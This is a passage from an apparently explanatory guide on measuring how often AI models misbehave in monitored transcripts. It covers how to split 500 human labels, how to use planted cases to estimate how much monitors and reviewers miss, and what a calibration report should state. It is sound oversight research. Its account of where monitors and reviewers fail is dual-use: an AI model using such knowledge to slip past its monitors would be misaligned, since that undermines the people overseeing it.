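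Egami and Shin's method gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it requires at least some groups of raters to be independent of each other. The bounds avoid this requirement but still assume that error rates measured on planted or re-examined cases apply to the transcripts of interest. Without outside evidence about accuracy, the range is 0% to 100%, no matter how many raters agree.

### Dividing a budget of 500 labels

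Labels spent on one purpose are not available for another. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that even a stronger judge or a larger panel uses up labels, because the developer has to calibrate and validate it. For the 10,000 transcripts in the running example, a reasonable division of 500 human labels would be:

| Labels | What reviewers label | What the developer learns |
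|---|---|---|
| 240 | Random transcripts | The rate that reviewers would report |
| 100 | Additional random unflagged transcripts | How much the monitor misses |
| 60 | Repeat ratings of a random subset by a second reviewer | How often reviewers disagree |
| 40 | Repeat ratings by an expert, mainly of marked transcripts | How often reviewers accuse falsely |
| 60 | Planted cases | How much the reviewers miss |

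The first two rows contain about 41 flagged and 299 unflagged transcripts, and the reviewers mark about 25 of them. The expert can re-examine all the marked transcripts, the few on which the two reviewers disagree, and some that both cleared. About six of the 25 marked transcripts will be harmless. An expert's verdict may cost several times as much as an ordinary one, in which case 40 expert verdicts are too many for this budget.

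After weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their true sizes, the developer can estimate the reviewers' rate to within about 3.0 points. Correcting for the reviewers' measured sensitivity, again with specificity fixed at 0.98, widens the margin to 4.8 points. Using all 500 labels on random transcripts would give an estimate of 8.8%, plus or minus 2.3 points. That interval would contain the true rate in this example, but the developer could not tell how biased the reviewers were.

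The 299 unflagged transcripts should contain about five misses that the reviewers recognise, but by chance there could easily be two or ten. The developer should therefore also run the monitor on the planted cases, which requires no extra labels and shows whether the monitor and the reviewers miss the same ones. Planted cases must not count towards the estimated rate of misbehaviour.

If the base rate were 1%, the 240 random transcripts would contain only two or three cases. The developer should then label flagged transcripts in place of some of the random ones and have an expert check every positive verdict.

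### What a calibration report should state

GovAI recommends that companies report their monitoring coverage, what happens to synthetic attacks at each stage, and how long detection takes. Together with the checks above, this suggests the following list:

- What question the reviewers answered, who they were, and whether they saw the scorer's verdict.
- How the developer chose the items, with the number and selection probability in each group.
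- The scorer's sensitivity and specificity, with counts, for each important kind of case. Overall agreement is not enough, because *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that labelers with the same number of errors can produce very different results in a later analysis, depending on which items they get wrong.
- The reviewers' own error rates, the evidence for them, and how closely the planted cases resemble real ones.
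- The share of activity monitored in each type of deployment.
- The share of planted cases that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.
- The raw and corrected rates, with sampling error separate from uncertainty about the reviewers.
- Any assumption that raters err independently, and how the result changes without it.
- The date, the versions of the scorer and the monitored model, and the changes that would require new labels.
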